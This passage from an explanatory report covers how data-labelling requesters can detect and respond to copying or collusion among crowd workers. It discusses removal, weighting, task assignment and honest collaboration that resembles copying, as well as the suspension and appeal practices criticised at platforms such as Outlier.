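| Remove all three | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Give the three one vote between them | 82% | 78% | 49% |
| Buy three new independent labels | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Removing a group's labels is a poor response when copying is the only suspicion. Removal gains nothing here if the group copied from an ordinary worker. If the flag was wrong, removal loses 14 percentage points, while counting the group as one rater loses only two. Removal makes sense when there is separate evidence that the answers are bad, such as failed test questions.

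New labels give the best results in every column, but three extra labels raise the price of an item by 60%. A requester can save money by replacing only the labels that could have changed the result. Similarly, when an index flags more than 60% of the students in a room, Colombia's exam authority has everyone there retake the exam under stricter supervision, so it doesn't have to decide who copied from whom.

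*Lowering a worker's weight* suits weaker evidence. Shejole and colleagues learn a weight for each worker from preference comparisons. When they added simulated spammers until 44% of the workforce were spammers, methods with such weights held up best. On the original data, comparisons of people's ages, their method was right 79.2% of the time, against 79.0% for an unweighted Bradley–Terry model. In simulations without adversaries, methods of this kind did slightly worse when data were sparse. Like the Dawid–Skene model, their method could give a colluding group high weights. A weight based on the copying probability would avoid this.

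Suspending an account affects only future labels, so the requester still has to decide what to do with the old ones. Suspension also harms an innocent worker more than any other response does.

| Evidence | Suitable response | Cost if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One pair agrees unusually often | Lower the pair's weight and collect more evidence | Slightly less accurate labels |
| A group still stands out after correction for multiple tests | Count the group as one rater | A small loss of accuracy |
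| The group also fails test questions | Remove its labels and buy new ones | The price of the new labels |
| Independent records, such as payment details, also link the accounts, and the workers have no good explanation | Suspend the accounts | Someone's income |

A requester who is unsure can stop counting a worker's labels during an investigation without stopping that person's pay.

### Assigning tasks to prevent and expose copying

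Workers can copy from each other only if they receive the same items. Suppose 1,000 workers give 100,000 photographs five labels each, so each worker labels 500. Under random assignment, two workers have an average of about two photographs in common. In a group of 20 accounts, only about 7% of the photographs each member receives would also go to another member. Group members can get many more of the same items on platforms where workers choose their own tasks.

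Limiting how many items any two workers both label helps less against large groups. If the limit is five, a member of a 20-account group could still share 95 items with the other 19 accounts.

Two shared photographs are far too few to detect copying in a pair. A compromise is to assign most items at random but have everyone label the same 20 as well, which adds 4% to the number of labels in this example. If those items have five options and workers are 80% accurate, an honest pair would agree on all 20 about once in 5,500 times. Among 499,500 pairs, about 90 honest ones would still match perfectly, so a perfect match is enough to shortlist a pair but not to accuse anyone.

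The requester can then give both workers in each shortlisted pair the same 100 new items. The follow-up test must use new answers because the old ones put the pair on the list. With 200 pairs on the list, the Bonferroni limit is one in 4,000 instead of one in ten million. On two-way questions like those in the earlier example, the follow-up would catch about 81% of the copying pairs that reached it, compared with 20% for the single test.

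Workers who discuss their tasks with each other will notice which shared items recur, as they would with test questions. Giving different sets to different parts of the workforce makes the repetition less obvious, but then the requester can compare only workers who received the same set.

The best evidence from real people that assignment affects copying comes from the Colombian exams. In May, everyone in a room took the same subject at once. In October, only a third of the room did, so students had fewer people to copy from, and the share of suspicious pairs fell sharply in nearly every exam. Romero and colleagues caution that the May and October students may have differed in other ways.

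Academic conferences have a similar problem, because reviewers can ask for particular papers. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, study researchers who recruit strangers on social media to request each other's papers and give them high scores. A conference can cap the probability that any reviewer receives any particular paper, though earlier research found that this lowers match quality by 5% to 15%. Xing and Brian point out that the randomness also prevents a colluder from telling whether a partner broke the deal or didn't get the paper. In their simulations, no detector scored above 0.322 on F1 (which combines precision and recall) against well-disguised colluders, so prevention matters more against them.

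Payment rules can also depend on how tasks are assigned. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, require that any two workers with a task in common also have different tasks. The bonus can then subtract agreement that comes from habit, as the peer-prediction score for language-model use does. But two people who recognise the same photograph and share an answer would still earn the bonus, which is a reason to combine the rule with random assignment.

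*Sensitive Task Assignments in Crowdsourcing Markets with Colluding Workers* (2018) estimates each pair's probability of colluding from past answers and uses these estimates to choose workers for sensitive tasks. None of these studies tests a small shared set combined with random assignment on real labellers. Requesters may not be able to try this combination, since *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) found that commercial platforms had adopted few of the quality methods that researchers propose.

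### Honest workers who look like colluders

Many crowd workers know and help one another. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) studied four platforms through surveys, 118 interviews in India and a small Mechanical Turk task that asked workers to mark their location on a map. About 10% of surveyed workers said they typically asked a forum, friend or relative when they didn't understand a task's instructions. Workers who had found the map task through a forum submitted 41% of its 4,856 responses, often in bursts. A detector that looks for accounts starting the same job together could flag many of these people.

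Some of this help does make labels less independent. One married couple on Microsoft's platform passed tasks to each other according to who was better at them. The requester loses little if only one of them answers each task, but it may get one person's opinion twice if both accounts label the same item. Other workers were only being cautious, such as a group of friends in Hyderabad who avoided sharing an internet connection because they feared suspension.

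Gray and colleagues recommend separating tasks that allow collaboration from tasks that need independent answers, such as producing training data, and stating the rule clearly. This would make enforcement fairer, because a worker who asks a friend about confusing instructions may not know that the requester objects.

Shared training can make workers' labels look copied. If guidelines tell workers to mark every slur as abusive, even in a quotation, those who follow them will agree on answers that others consider wrong. A requester should compare flagged workers with others who had the same training. If the guidelines are the problem, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends improving them rather than filtering out difficult items, which can reduce the diversity of the data.

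Groups with a minority view are the hardest case. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common spam filters on two sets of opinions, safety ratings for conversational AI and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers. Earlier researchers had identified spammers in both. The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers, most of whom answered much like everyone else. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer.

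On the safety ratings, two of the filters identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody would have, but only when they removed a small share of annotators. On the survey, none did. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average ratings drifted away from those of the genuine workers. *ARTICLE* (2024) describes two filters that each removed about 30% of annotators from one dataset, but the two groups removed only partly overlapped.

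For preference data, such a mistake changes whose values a model learns. In the earlier example where a fifth of the votes always go to reply B, removing those votes raises A's lead in reward score from 0.58 to 1.39. The votes would be identical whether they came from one person with many accounts or from a religious community that objects to reply A. Removing the extra accounts corrects the reward model in the first case, but removing the community's members in the second teaches the model to ignore them.

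Workers' answers on unrelated topics may show whether they are copying or share the same beliefs. People who share a religion have no particular reason to agree about which of two almost identical recipes is clearer, but accounts that copy every answer will agree about that too. A group that copies only on the disputed topic would pass this check, so the requester would also need evidence other than the answers.

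### Suspensions, appeals and unpaid wages

An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had worked roughly five hours a day for three days and earned $20 to $30. According to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier then suspended the account for an unspecified policy breach and paid nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions, so we can't tell whether the worker had broken a rule.

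Other complaints are similar. A petition, *Stop Outlier AI Scale AI from withholding earned wages from contractors*, demands the release of withheld pay, written reasons for closing accounts, a fair appeal process, and an end to closures without notice while payment is pending. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* reports that people who contacted the firm had no way to challenge an automated system that controlled their work and income. An anonymous Glassdoor review, *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project*, describes a seemingly automated reply claiming that a human had reviewed the case, and says Outlier refused to share the signals behind its decision.

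These sources have limits. The petitioners want their money, the law firm is looking for clients, and nobody can check the anonymous review. They agree about the lack of explanation, but none shows how many suspensions were mistaken or how many Outlier reversed.

Lawsuits have focused on employment status. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), a former Outlier worker accused Scale AI of misclassifying workers as contractors and using algorithms to reduce their pay. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* reports that Scale settled the case for $12.5 million while denying liability. The settlement therefore doesn't establish that Scale suspended anyone unfairly.

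Gray and colleagues report that platform operators keep their criteria for suspension vague so that cheats can't work around them, and reviewers on OpenAI projects were told to do something similar. But honest workers who don't know why they were suspended can't offer an innocent explanation, such as a spouse using the same computer. Outlier says it investigates suspicious accounts promptly.

Wrongly removing a worker can cost them a lot of income. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, so losing the account would cost them about $435 a week.

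A platform could notify a flagged worker without revealing how its detector works. It could name the project, the dates and the general accusation ("your answers match another account's"), then let the worker respond and label some new items under supervision. Good work under supervision would show that the person can do the job, but not who gave the earlier answers. A reviewer, preferably someone who had no part in the first decision, would still have to weigh the worker's explanation against the original evidence.
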